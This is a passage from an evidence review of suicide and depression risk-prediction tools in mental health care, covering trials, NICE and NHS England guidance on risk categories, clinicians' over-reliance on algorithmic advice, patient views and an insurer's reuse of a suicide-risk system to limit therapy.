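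Browning and colleagues tested this with 913 patients in five European countries. When the algorithm predicted that a patient would not respond to treatment, it prompted the doctor to consider changing it. After eight weeks, 55.9% of patients in the PReDicT group had responded, meaning their depression score had at least halved, compared with 51.8% in usual care. The difference could easily have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56).

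Doctors acted on the predictions, whereas they often ignored suicide flags. They changed the medication of 65% of patients with a prediction of no response, compared with 20% of similar patients in usual care. But most of the changes were higher doses of the same drug, which may not help much. The predictions were also poor. They were right 57.5% of the time, and predicting a response for everyone would have been almost as accurate, since about 52% of patients in usual care responded.

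Patients in the PReDicT group had slightly less anxiety at eight weeks, by 0.7 points on the 21-point GAD-7, and functioned somewhat better at 24 weeks. The difference in functioning had faded by 48 weeks. Both outcomes were planned, but they were among many, so these positive results are weaker evidence than the neutral result on the main outcome. The sponsor, P1vital Products, owned the algorithm, and several of the researchers, including the first author, held shares in the company.

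A later economic analysis, *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* (Perić, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), gives the test little more support. Quality of life on a standard measure rose by 0.139 with the test and 0.140 without it. The probability that the test was cost-effective was between 46% and 59% across the trial, but above 80% in the UK. Patients in both groups improved and cost society less than before. Perić and colleagues suggest that close monitoring, which both groups received, may have been valuable in itself.

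A newer tool, PETRUSHKA, has better results. It uses a patient's history, symptoms and demographic details to predict how well different antidepressants would work, then takes account of which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to this tool or to usual prescribing. By eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped the drug they were first prescribed, compared with 27% in usual care (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

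Staying on a drug is useful only if the drug helps. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), symptoms did not differ between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 1.9 points lower with PETRUSHKA after adjustment, but only 129 patients in each group supplied a score, fewer than half of those randomised. Cipriani and colleagues say that the missing data limit the results, as does the lack of blinding, since patients and doctors knew which group each patient was in.

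The University of Oxford (2026), which developed PETRUSHKA, announced that its trial was the first to show that a clinical prediction tool in mental health was effective. That is hard to reconcile with the stratified care trial, which had met its main outcome more than four years earlier. In both trials, the tool did more than predict. PETRUSHKA also gave patients a structured say in the choice of drug, and it led doctors to choose different drugs, most often mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while doctors in the other group favoured sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. A conversation about side effects, without any algorithm, might have achieved much of the same result. Gregory Simon, who led the work on the Mental Health Research Network's suicide models, wrote an accompanying editorial. He supports choosing drugs by patients' preferences because this adds little cost or delay,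 whereas decades of research on genetic and other biological markers have not produced reliable predictors.

Psychiatric Times also reports that the benefit appeared in primary care but not among patients treated by psychiatrists. Simon suggests that psychiatrists know the drugs better and that their patients are more motivated to continue. Either could be true, but subtracting the primary care patients from the total leaves only 33 people treated by psychiatrists, eight of whom stopped their drug. That is too few to tell whether the tool works in specialist care. The trial's leader, Andrea Cipriani, told ConsultantLive, a medical news site, that people should not automatically trust any such tool for patients unlike those it was built on.

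### When a PHQ-9 total is taken for a diagnosis

All of these tools depend on questionnaire totals, and clinicians can misread a total even when no algorithm is involved. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, a recommended cut-off for screening, means that the patient has reported enough symptoms in the past two weeks to justify a proper assessment. Poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating all add points, but they can also come from physical illness, grief or another psychiatric disorder.

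Of the 951 patients in the stratified care trial, 802 scored above the PHQ-9 cut-off, but only 483 had depression or another mood disorder recorded as their main diagnosis. Most of the others had an anxiety disorder. So at least a third of those above the cut-off had a different main problem, though many of them may also have been depressed. A clinician who relied on the PHQ-9 alone might have offered treatment for depression to someone who needed therapy for trauma.

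Clinicians should also interpret the same score, such as 12, differently depending on where they see the patient. Suppose the cut-off has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. In a therapy service where half of the patients are depressed, 85% of those who score above the cut-off will have depression. In a general practice where 10% are depressed, only 39% will have it.

A PHQ-9 total below the cut-off of 10 can also be falsely reassuring. A fall from 11 to 9 is within the measurement error, so it doesn't show that the patient has recovered. A patient can also score well below 10 while reporting thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day on item 9.

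### When the score becomes a target

A health service can also use symptom scores to judge its own performance. IAPT uses a measure called reliable recovery, which requires a patient to finish treatment below the cut-offs for both depression and anxiety, with a reliable improvement and no reliable deterioration on either scale. This demanding standard is reasonable to track, but it can count a patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 15 to 9 as recovered while excluding one who improves much more, from 25 to 11.

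If managers reward the recovery rate, the easiest way to raise it is to treat people who were likely to recover anyway. In the trial's stepped care group, depression remitted in 48.3% of standard cases and 33.8% of complex ones. At those rates, a service where 40% of patients were complex would look worse than one where 10% were, with a remission rate of about 42.5% rather than 47%, even if both treated patients equally well.

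The timing of the score also matters, because both English trials took it from the last session the patient attended, and therapists have some influence over when that is. A therapist under pressure to meet a target might end treatment in a good week, or let the patient see how much depends on the answers. Delgadillo and colleagues warn that they could not rule out biased answers in their own trial, because patients reported all the outcomes themselves. A target gives therapists a further reason to encourage favourable answers.

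Prediction could make comparisons between services fairer. A service could estimate each patient's chance of recovery at the start, add up the estimates, and compare the total with the number who recovered. Treating complex patients would then no longer count against it. The estimates would need protection from manipulation, because a service could appear to perform better by recording patients as more severely ill at the start than they were.

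## Should a score decide who is offered care?

A score can lead a health service to offer someone more help, as in REACH VET, or to refuse help they would otherwise have received. In Britain, the dispute is mainly about refusal. British mental health services have long classed patients as at high, medium or low risk of suicide, most often after hospital treatment for self-harm. According to Spittal and colleagues, high-risk patients typically get priority for psychiatric admission, close observation by nurses, or faster and more frequent treatment in the community. Low-risk patients get less care, and some may get none.

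### What British services did with the categories

The best information comes from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), a research programme at the University of Manchester that collects data on UK patients who die by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. In *The assessment of clinical risk in mental health services*, Appleby, Kapur and colleagues (2018) surveyed current practice. They asked all 85 NHS organisations that provided specialist mental health care for their main risk assessment form, and all of them replied.

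| Feature of the main form | Number of services |
|---|---|
| Aims to predict behaviour | 81 |
| Result determines how staff manage the patient | 80 |
| Sets treatment thresholds for different levels of risk | 75 |
| Consists largely of tick boxes | 72 |
| Devised or adapted locally | 60 |
| Covers suicidal ideation | 56 |
| Includes a safety plan | 10 |

A third of the forms had no item on suicidal thoughts. In an accompanying online survey, only 42% of the clinicians who answered a question about validation said the form they used had been validated.

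The survey covered what the forms were designed to do, not what staff did with them. Appleby and colleagues write in one place that the result "determines" management and in another that it helps to "inform" care. The difference could matter greatly to a patient with a low score. All 85 forms had space for a written account, and many clinicians described the forms as a memory aid to use alongside their own judgement.

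Nobody seems to have counted the people whom services turned away because of a low rating. The clearest evidence that this happened is in *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England. Members of NICE's committee on self-harm report there that, in their experience, people sometimes could not get certain treatments unless staff had rated them "high" risk. This suggests that the practice existed, but it does not establish how common it was or what happened to those who went without.

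### Most patients who died had a low rating

*Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,602 patients who died by suicide in the UK and Jersey between 2013 and 2023, about a quarter of all suicides there. At the last contact, clinicians had judged the immediate risk of suicide low or absent for 11,750 of them, or 81% of those with a recorded rating. This share did not change over the period. It was lower among patients under the care of crisis teams (61%) than among others (84%).

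NHS England's April 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls this the "low-risk paradox" and treats it as proof that prediction tools and risk categories do not work. The figure does show that a service offering care only to patients with higher ratings would have excluded four in five of those who died, which is a strong reason not to refuse care because of a low rating.

The Inquiry's finding that 81% of the patients who died by suicide had been rated as low risk does not prove that the ratings were uninformative, because the Inquiry has no matching figures for patients who did not die. Suppose clinicians had rated 95% of all their patients as low risk. The other 5% would then account for 19% of the deaths, and would have died by suicide at about four and a half times the rate of the rest. If clinicians had rated only 81% of all patients as low risk, the ratings would have been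 no better than chance.

A low rating is also to be expected for an outcome this rare. In England in 2023, 35.5 of every 100,000 people using mental health services died by suicide. The 81% refers to immediate risk, but 54% of the patients died more than a week after their last contact. The clinicians answered a questionnaire sent after the death, so hindsight or fear of blame may have affected their answers.

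Above all, the 81% describes clinicians' judgements, which a form may have influenced, so it is evidence against unaided judgement at least as much as against scores. Formal categories did no better in *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service*, an Australian study of 68 people who died by suicide within 31 days of contact with the service. About 70% had received a formal risk assessment. Staff had classed 75% as low risk and nobody as high risk.

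### What the English guidance says

NICE's *Self-harm* (2022) makes six recommendations about risk tools, four of which are prohibitions. Staff should not use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should not use an overall rating of low, medium or high risk for either purpose. The other two recommendations are that staff focus on the person's needs and safety, and that mental health professionals include a "risk formulation", a written explanation of the person's risks, in every full assessment.

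The guideline applies only to people who have self-harmed, and services are not legally bound to follow it. An earlier NICE guideline had already advised against using scores to predict suicide or allocate treatment, so most of the forms in the 2018 survey went against national advice. The earlier guideline did suggest that staff might use the tools as prompts or to measure change. The 2022 committee considered using tools to aid assessment but decided that the harms outweighed the benefits.

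NHS England's guidance extends the prohibitions to all mental health practitioners in England, for patients of any age, whether or not they have self-harmed. It calls risk categories "still widespread" but "unacceptable". Practitioners should stop describing people as low, medium or high risk, and services should remove the categories from their record systems. All NHS-funded services should comply, and NHS England strongly encourages private and charitable providers to do the same. Coroners and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, are among those expected to monitor progress.

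Staff can still ask about suicidal thoughts, and a checklist may help as a private reminder. NHS England suggests alerting a colleague with a sentence such as "I'm very concerned about their safety today". That is still a judgement about risk, which a clinician can hardly avoid making when deciding whether someone can safely go home tonight, but no rule ties it to a fixed package of care.

Services are starting to move away from risk ratings. HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, advised organisations in 2024 to stop asking for evidence of high, medium and low ratings. CHFT, the hospital trust for Calderdale and Huddersfield, has rewritten its electronic screening form for adults to follow the new guidance. NCISH is helping services abandon their scales, and another 50 organisations joined this work in its second year, according to *Implementing a personalised approach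 to risk*.

Some places still use risk categories. National Health Executive's *Mental health in hospital* describes a Royal College of Emergency Medicine programme that checked whether emergency departments observed medium- and high-risk patients throughout their stay. In the latest year, staff appropriately observed 48.6% of high-risk patients. Using a rating this way gives some patients extra protection during the visit without determining what care they get afterwards.

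### What replaces the score

Under the NICE guideline, a mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment as soon as possible after every episode of self-harm. The professional asks why the person self-harmed, what matters to them, and what psychological, social or practical help they need. The assessment should also cover their history, current problems that could change, upcoming events and personal strengths. Staff should not delay the assessment until medical treatment is over or a breath test shows that the person is sober.

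The professional and the patient then work out an explanation of the patient's difficulties, which NHS England calls a safety formulation. At a minimum, it covers the present problem, what increases the risk and what reduces it. NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. Jamil is more likely to act on suicidal thoughts when he drinks, has migraines or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business make him less likely to do so. This account gives Jamil and the clinician things to work on that a label of "medium risk" would not, such as treating his migraines and talking about alcohol.

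The last part is a safety plan, which the patient and clinician write together. A widely used version has six steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs of a crisis.
2. Use coping methods that have worked before.
3. Find company or activities that distract from the distress.
4. Ask friends or family for help.
5. Contact professional services.
6. Make the surroundings safer.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. Safety planning has some support from trials, including the one by Richards and colleagues in primary care, though practices in that trial introduced it together with other changes. Spittal and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy is effective in people who have self-harmed, without selecting them by risk.

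Formulation has much less support. NICE looked for studies that compared risk assessment plus formulation with risk assessment alone, or with neither, and found none. *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice* (Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues, 2022), on which NHS England modelled its approach, relies partly on interviews with patients. The patients did not mind questions about suicide but disliked scripted ones, and said they were more likely to be open with a clinician who listened. That is a good reason to change how clinicians ask, but it doesn't show that formulation prevents suicide. Hawton and colleagues also acknowledge a lack of evidence that protective factors, such as family support, lower near-term risk.

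Offering something to everyone does not guarantee that it works, either. England recently began to require follow-up within 72 hours of discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Suicides in the first week after discharge used to peak on days 3 and 5, but in 2020–2023 they peaked on days 4 and 6. Appleby and colleagues are concerned that early follow-up may have postponed some deaths instead of preventing them. Each of the later peaks was only about 20 deaths, so the shift could be due to chance. But Appleby and colleagues also estimate that the suicide rate in the three months after discharge rose in 2021–2023, so there is no sign yet that the rule has reduced it.

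### The case against allocating care by score

Keith Hawton, Nav Kapur, Matthew Spittal, Greg Carter and Matthew Large, who are among the best-known critics of risk categories, argue that no score is accurate enough to justify withholding care. Most repeat self-harm and most suicides occur in the lower-risk groups because most patients are in those groups. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk*, a list of studies with short summaries, includes an estimate that limiting help to high-risk patients would prevent fewer than one in five repeat episodes of self-harm.

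Hawton and colleagues also argue that risk changes too quickly for a category to be of much use. They cite research in which nearly half of people who had attempted suicide said they had thought about it for ten minutes or less beforehand. They also describe a US study of 132 psychiatric patients who died by suicide within 30 days of an evaluation. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts, and half of those who denied them died within two days. A low score would have been falsely reassuring whether these patients were hiding suicidal thoughts or had none at the time.

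Spittal and colleagues therefore want every patient treated in hospital for self-harm to receive an assessment of their needs and a response to them, treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare proven to help.

### The case for a validated model

Seena Fazel and colleagues reply that mental health services already ration care. Staff are limited, so someone has to decide who gets help first, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that these decisions currently rest on subjective judgement. A validated model would give patients with the same history the same score, and a service could compare its predictions with later outcomes. Using the model could also leave clinicians more time to discuss the patient's needs.

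Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also criticise how NICE reached its position. NICE asked whether risk assessment improves patients' lives, but the two studies in its review only compared how well different professionals predicted repeat self-harm. One compared emergency staff with mental health staff, and the other compared nurses with psychiatrists. Neither tested a model or a scale. NICE left out the large body of research on how accurately models predict, and its committee based most of the recommendations on experience. NHS England then applied those recommendations to a much wider group of patients without reviewing the evidence again.

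These criticisms are largely fair. The committee's decision not to call for research is especially hard to defend. It thought new evidence would be unlikely to affect practice, but a good trial showing that a model reduced self-harm should affect it. NICE has a stronger case for forbidding services to refuse care because of a score. When nobody has shown that a tool improves care, the risk of turning away someone who needs help is a good reason for caution.

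Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that refusal of care is a valid concern, but say that nobody has tested whether it happens more often with tools than without them. They also oppose introducing models before researchers have tested their accuracy in new patients and their effects on care. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Neither defends the home-made forms that the Inquiry found in most British services, and a good case for a model such as OxMIS would not justify using those forms.

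Like Fazel, the critics have reputations at stake. Hawton and Kapur co-wrote the review by Spittal and colleagues and did much of the research behind NHS England's guidance.

### When care is scarce, and when it is not

The answer depends heavily on the supply of care, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people come to hospital after self-harm and 160 of them will self-harm again within a year, which is the 16% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use. Suppose also that a course of therapy would stop a quarter of those 160 from doing so.

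With 1,000 places, the service can offer therapy to everyone and prevent repeat self-harm in 40 people. Turning away the 800 patients with the lowest scores would save money but leave many of those 40 without help. The critics are clearly right in this case. Some patients will need a different kind of help, or none, but clinicians should identify them by asking about their needs. A score could still matter for compulsory admission, where the decision rule requires a high risk.

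Now suppose the service has only 200 places. The table compares four ways to use the same budget, assuming that clinicians would identify 30% of those who will self-harm again, a model would identify 40%, and a cheaper form of help for everyone would be 10% effective.

| Use of the budget | Helped, of the 160 who would repeat | People who avoid repeat self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 therapy places by lottery | 32 | 8 |
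| 200 therapy places by clinicians' judgement | 48 | 12 |
| 200 therapy places by model | 64 | 16 |
| Cheaper help for all 1,000 | 160 | 16 |

Fazel's argument is strong here, because banning scores does not create more places, and the service would do better with the model than with judgement if the model were more accurate. But that greater accuracy has to be shown for the patients and the decision in question. Many scales would fail this test. One study on the University of Manchester's list found that most scales did no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings after self-harm, and some did considerably worse.

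The critics' best answer to scarcity is to offer everyone cheaper help, as in the bottom row. In this example that does as well as the model, but if the help were only 5% effective, it would do no better than the lottery. The model's advantage over the lottery depends just as much on how well treatment works, because the model ranks people by risk and not by how much they would benefit. If therapy were half as effective for the people with the highest scores, the model would also do no better than the lottery.

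Even with the model, 96 of the 160 people who will self-harm again get no therapy. Everyone not offered therapy would therefore still need an assessment, a safety plan and an easy way to come back. A score might help decide who gets therapy first, but a low score would not be a good reason to send someone home without any care.

NICE itself asks general practitioners to do some ranking, by giving priority for referral to people whose distress is high or rising, whose self-harm is becoming more frequent or serious, or whose suicidal intent is increasing. These criteria are sensible, and they are partly signs of risk. A doctor who applies them using their own judgement is still rationing care, and leaves less of a record for checking whether the choices were fair. A model's choices would be easier to check, but only if the service kept the records and reviewed them. However, because a model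 is consistent, a mistake in it would affect every patient with the same characteristics.

*Against a high-risk strategy in the prevention of suicide* (1998) offers a possible compromise. It proposed a basic intervention for everyone who has self-harmed, with clinical skill and risk assessment used to find people who might benefit from more intensive treatment. The University of Manchester lists the article among the evidence against risk tools, but the article objects to relying on risk assessment alone, not to using it to offer some people more treatment.

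### How US policy differs

US policy focuses more on people at risk whom nobody has asked about suicide. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and other health care organisations, has required screening for suicidal ideation since 2019. Staff must use a validated questionnaire to screen patients aged 12 and over whose main reason for care is a mental health or substance use problem. In January 2026, the Joint Commission moved its hospital requirements on suicide into a new set of National Performance Goals.

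The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, found too little evidence to judge whether the benefits of screening for suicide risk in primary care outweigh the harms. It reached this conclusion for children and adolescents in 2022 and for adults in 2023. Spittal and colleagues summarise this as not recommending screening, which is easy to misread as advice against it. The Task Force does recommend screening adults and adolescents for depression. Clinics often use the PHQ-9 for this, so many patients answer item 9 anyway.

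The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense issued their current joint guideline on suicide risk in 2024. Seyedsalehi and Fazel consider it more balanced than NICE's. The joint guideline treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care, but says that the effects of risk models on suicide, self-harm and costs still need evaluation. It makes these models a research priority and warns that they could worsen existing biases.

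The US and English policies differ partly because they cover different patients. NICE is concerned with people who have already self-harmed, and expects a professional to assess each of them fully. A US health system that screens everyone who attends its mental health clinics may not have enough staff to assess them all fully, so it uses the questionnaire to decide who gets a full assessment. A patient who wrongly screens negative may miss out on care, much as a British patient with a low rating might.

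In an English mental health service, a programme like REACH VET would conflict with NHS England's guidance. The guidance forbids using tools to decide who is offered treatment, and it makes no exception for scores used only to offer extra care.

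## What harm comes from trusting a score too much or using it for another purpose?

In the clearest documented misuse of a suicide risk tool, a US insurer took a system meant to find patients at risk of suicide and used it to limit therapy. Experiments have also shown that wrong machine advice can lead clinicians to choose worse treatments. There is much less evidence that false alarms harm patients. Patients and ethicists fear unneeded admissions, police visits and stigma, but there seems to be no published case of a risk model's flag causing any of these.

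### Acting on a wrong flag, or trusting a missing one

Over-reliance takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, for example by admitting a flagged patient to hospital when neither the interview nor the family gives cause for concern. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them. For example, they might not ask about suicidal thoughts because the record shows no flag.

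A clinician can act on a false alarm without relying too much on the score. For example, one who asks a flagged patient about suicidal thoughts, finds no reason for concern and leaves the treatment unchanged has used the flag properly.

Omission errors could do more damage, because at the usual thresholds the models miss more than half of the people who later attempt suicide or die by it. Suppose clinicians already ask 80% of their patients about suicidal thoughts, and a new model flags 40 of every 100 patients who will attempt suicide. If the clinicians now ask everyone flagged, they will ask 8 more of those 100 patients. But they would lose that gain if the share they ask among the other 60 fell from 80% to about 67%. No study seems to have measured whether clinicians ask unflagged patients less often once a suicide risk model is in use.

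The evidence so far is that clinicians ignore suicide flags more often than they overreact to them (a commission error). At Kaiser Permanente Washington, clinicians rarely completed an assessment when the model was the only reason for it. Clinicians expect to respond more readily. Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, surveyed 139 mental health clinicians, 68 of whom gave complete answers. Of these, 88% said that knowing which features had produced a flag would influence their treatment. They were more likely to change a decision because of increased thoughts of suicide than because of age or physical illness. A flag may therefore have the most effect when it is based on something the clinician could have learned by asking the patient.

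In the survey, 21% of respondents also said they would react to a flag with a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. Even when the flag is correct, such a promise can falsely reassure the clinician without helping the patient.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known mental health experiment on this question concerns antidepressant choice, not suicide risk. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them in psychiatry, to choose a drug for hypothetical patients with depression. Each clinician saw 17 cases: five without advice, eight with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves but told the clinicians it came from machine-learning models.

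Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a worst one (0). A clinician's score for a case was the experts' most common rating of the drug that the clinician chose.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the patient's features that supposedly explained it | 0.262 |

Wrong advice clearly lowered the clinicians' scores, while the small gain from correct advice could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the advice was correct, yet the average score with advice was 0.356, almost the same as without it. On these averages, a tool that was right less than about two-thirds of the time would do more harm than good. The clinicians also followed too little of the correct advice, since following every recommendation would have given them a score of 0.667.

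Participants seemed unaware that wrong advice was affecting them. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But people more familiar with machine learning did not choose better. They tended to have lower scores and higher confidence.

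Clinicians who have used suicide risk models complain that they cannot see what produced a score. In this experiment, explaining advice with the patient's features did not protect clinicians from errors. They did worst when wrong advice came with this kind of explanation. The gap between that and wrong advice with no explanation (0.298) could be chance, so the result does not prove that explanations make matters worse.

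The scores measure agreement with five experts, not whether patients recovered. The experiment may also understate over-reliance in a clinic, where staff use the same model for years. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians had no chance to build trust in any one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did allow trust to develop. It gave 27 radiologists correct suggestions for their first 10 mammograms and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This effect was larger than the one Jacobs and colleagues found, but trust may not be the main reason, because reading a mammogram is very different from choosing an antidepressant.

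Distrust of AI does not necessarily protect clinicians from wrong advice either. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) gave 83 psychiatrists and trainees in Canada treatment recommendations for a hypothetical patient with depression, telling some that the recommendations came from AI and others that they came from a psychiatrist. Participants rated correct recommendations lower if they believed AI was the source, but the label made no clear difference to their ratings of wrong ones. The study recorded opinions of the advice, not treatment decisions.

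Inexperienced clinicians may be especially vulnerable to trusting a tool too much. In a study of autism diagnosis, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each assessed four real cases, two of them with a tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. The trainee result appears to rest on only four decisions, so it is weak evidence and needs testing in a larger study. Overall, clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

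Clinicians may not learn to correct these errors through experience with a tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Learning would probably be even harder with suicide risk scores, because most flagged patients do not attempt suicide whatever the clinician does, and a clinician may never hear about an attempt treated elsewhere.

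### What a false alarm could do to a patient

The most serious feared harm is compulsory admission. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* argues that clinicians commonly admit patients they rate as high risk, by force if they think it necessary, even where guidelines advise against basing decisions on such ratings. One reason it gives is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received. A score seen before the interview could have that effect.

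*Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* argues that no study has shown that admission reduces the risk of suicide, and that admission, especially when compulsory, may itself cause some suicides. Its argument about false alarms is strong, since most people held because of a high-risk rating would not have died by suicide. The claim that admission may cause suicides is less certain, because hospitals admit the people they are most worried about, and we would expect a higher suicide rate among them even if admission helped.

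These arguments concern risk assessment by clinicians. The evaluation of REACH VET gives some evidence against the fear, because flagged veterans had fewer psychiatric admissions than expected from the comparison, but admissions might rise in a service that sent its flags to an emergency department instead of a coordinator. The evaluation also counted all psychiatric admissions together, so it does not show whether compulsory ones rose or fell.

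Some patients also fear a welfare check, in which police visit someone's home to see whether they are safe. The closest evidence concerns mental health flags in police records, not clinical risk scores. The review *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems* cites a study by Kane and colleagues in which people with such a flag were more likely to be charged and spent longer in custody than people without one. The flag may not have been the cause, because flagged people may differ from others in many other ways. Still, the finding is a good reason for a health service to keep its scores out of police systems.

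A high-risk flag can also remain in the record long after a crisis has passed. Another clinician might then attribute the patient's chest pain to anxiety, or be slower to believe what the patient says. Such harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether a stored suicide risk score changes later care. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, an ethical critique, argues that routine risk assessment amounts to a screening programme and should meet the same standards, including informed choice and confidentiality. It warns that being rated high risk may harm people psychologically and bring them no health benefit.

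Asking about suicide does not appear to be harmful in itself. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal ideation. Fear of planting the idea is therefore a poor reason not to ask a patient whom a score has flagged. But the review does not show that the help offered afterwards is safe, and the trial of online skills training by Simon and colleagues suggests that it may not be.

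### What patients in three health systems said

For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients. Forty came from the pilots at Kaiser Permanente Washington and HealthPartners, and 22 came from Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which had not yet introduced a model. Nearly everyone invited from Northwest had reported suicidal ideation on item 9 in the past year, so they resembled patients a model might flag.

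Of the 62 patients, 42 reacted positively to the idea of calculating suicide risk from health records, 12 had mixed feelings and eight were against it. Many saw no difference between this and using records to predict cancer or heart disease. Others doubted that a model could work without facts that records often lack, such as a family history of suicide. Fifty found it acceptable for the health system to contact patients it considered at risk.

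Thirteen patients worried, without being prompted, that such contact could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen patients, including one from the first group, feared coercive treatment or legal consequences. Some of them had previously been admitted against their will or had a police welfare check. One patient's first thought was "what are you going to do to me?" A model could therefore make some people less candid with their clinicians, including those who most need help.

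Patients in the two pilots described little harm. Very few recalled feeling anxious during a recent conversation about suicide, and none said it had damaged their relationship with the clinician or made their mental health worse. One found the call from a case manager unhelpful in itself but still supportive.

These interviews are reassuring about the conversations but provide little evidence about how patients feel about being flagged, because both pilots kept the model hidden from patients. Some of those interviewed could not remember any conversation about suicide, and most did not know that the model had flagged them, so it is still unknown how patients would react to discovering a secret score. Only 62 of the 146 people invited took part, and those who most distrusted the health system may have been less likely to reply.

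The patients wanted to hear about their risk from a mental health professional trained to discuss suicide, ideally their own therapist. In an earlier survey of 1,357 members of a large health system, which Yarborough and colleagues cite, respondents wanted only trusted clinicians to have access to the information.

### The wrong outcome, period or population

A score can mislead even a clinician who uses it in good faith. A clinician might use OxMIS, which predicts only deaths by suicide, to judge the risk of an attempt, even though the Army's data showed that one outcome is a poor proxy for the other. A clinician might also use it for someone whose only diagnosis is depression, although its developers did not design it for such patients.

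It is just as easy to confuse the time periods that scores cover. If a patient's risk of a suicide attempt stayed at 5% in every 90-day period, the risk over a year would be about 19%. A 1% risk over a year averages less than 0.1% a month. Neither conversion is reliable for a real patient, because risk often rises in a crisis and falls afterwards.

Moving a model to a new population can make its estimates wrong even if it ranks patients as well as before. If the patterns of predictors among people with and without the outcome are the same in both places, the correct odds are

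new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in the new population / base-rate odds in the old one)

In the Mental Health Research Network data, suicide attempts followed 0.62% of specialty visits and 0.26% of primary care visits. If a given score changed the odds of an attempt by the same factor in both settings, a patient scored at 5% by the specialty model would have a risk of about 2.2% in primary care. The network avoided this problem by fitting a separate model for each setting.

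A score can also rank patients less accurately in a different setting. Vanderbilt's model did reasonably well in general hospital settings but was barely better than guessing in psychiatric ones. The Columbia screener, a questionnaire, worked well at Vanderbilt, but *Beyond risk* cites large US and Swedish studies of emergency care in which the scale hardly distinguished between patients. One likely reason is that many people who seek emergency psychiatric help have suicidal thoughts, so reporting them doesn't set a patient apart. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* warns that a health system probably can't just copy a published algorithm and will need to test it on its own data.

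Clinicians can also mistake a ranking for a forecast about one person. A system that flags the top 5% of patients will always flag someone, even in a clinic where nobody is going to attempt suicide. Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a risk of 5%, and a second model also uses data on recent bereavement. The second model might correctly divide them into 20 with a risk of 17% and 80 with a risk of 2%. Both models are well calibrated, yet their estimates differ for every patient. So a clinician who learns something important that the model leaves out should not treat its estimate as the patient's true risk.

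### When someone outside the clinic uses the tool

The best documented case involves the insurer UnitedHealth, which, according to DCReport (2024), had created an algorithmic system called ALERT to identify patients at risk of suicide. A federal law then required most health plans to cover mental health care on the same terms as physical care, so insurers could no longer charge more for it or limit visits more strictly. They could still refuse to pay for treatment they considered medically unnecessary. Reviewing every case would have been expensive, but ALERT could pick out unusual cases to review.

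The insurer used its algorithms to find therapists it thought gave too much therapy and patients it thought received too much. It then scrutinised their cases and cut off payments, according to the ProPublica investigation carried by InsuranceNewsNet. The tool was intended to find people who might need more care. Using it to reduce care conflicts with that purpose, since a patient correctly identified as being at risk may well need frequent therapy. However, reusing the system in this way is not the same as refusing someone therapy because of a high suicide risk score.

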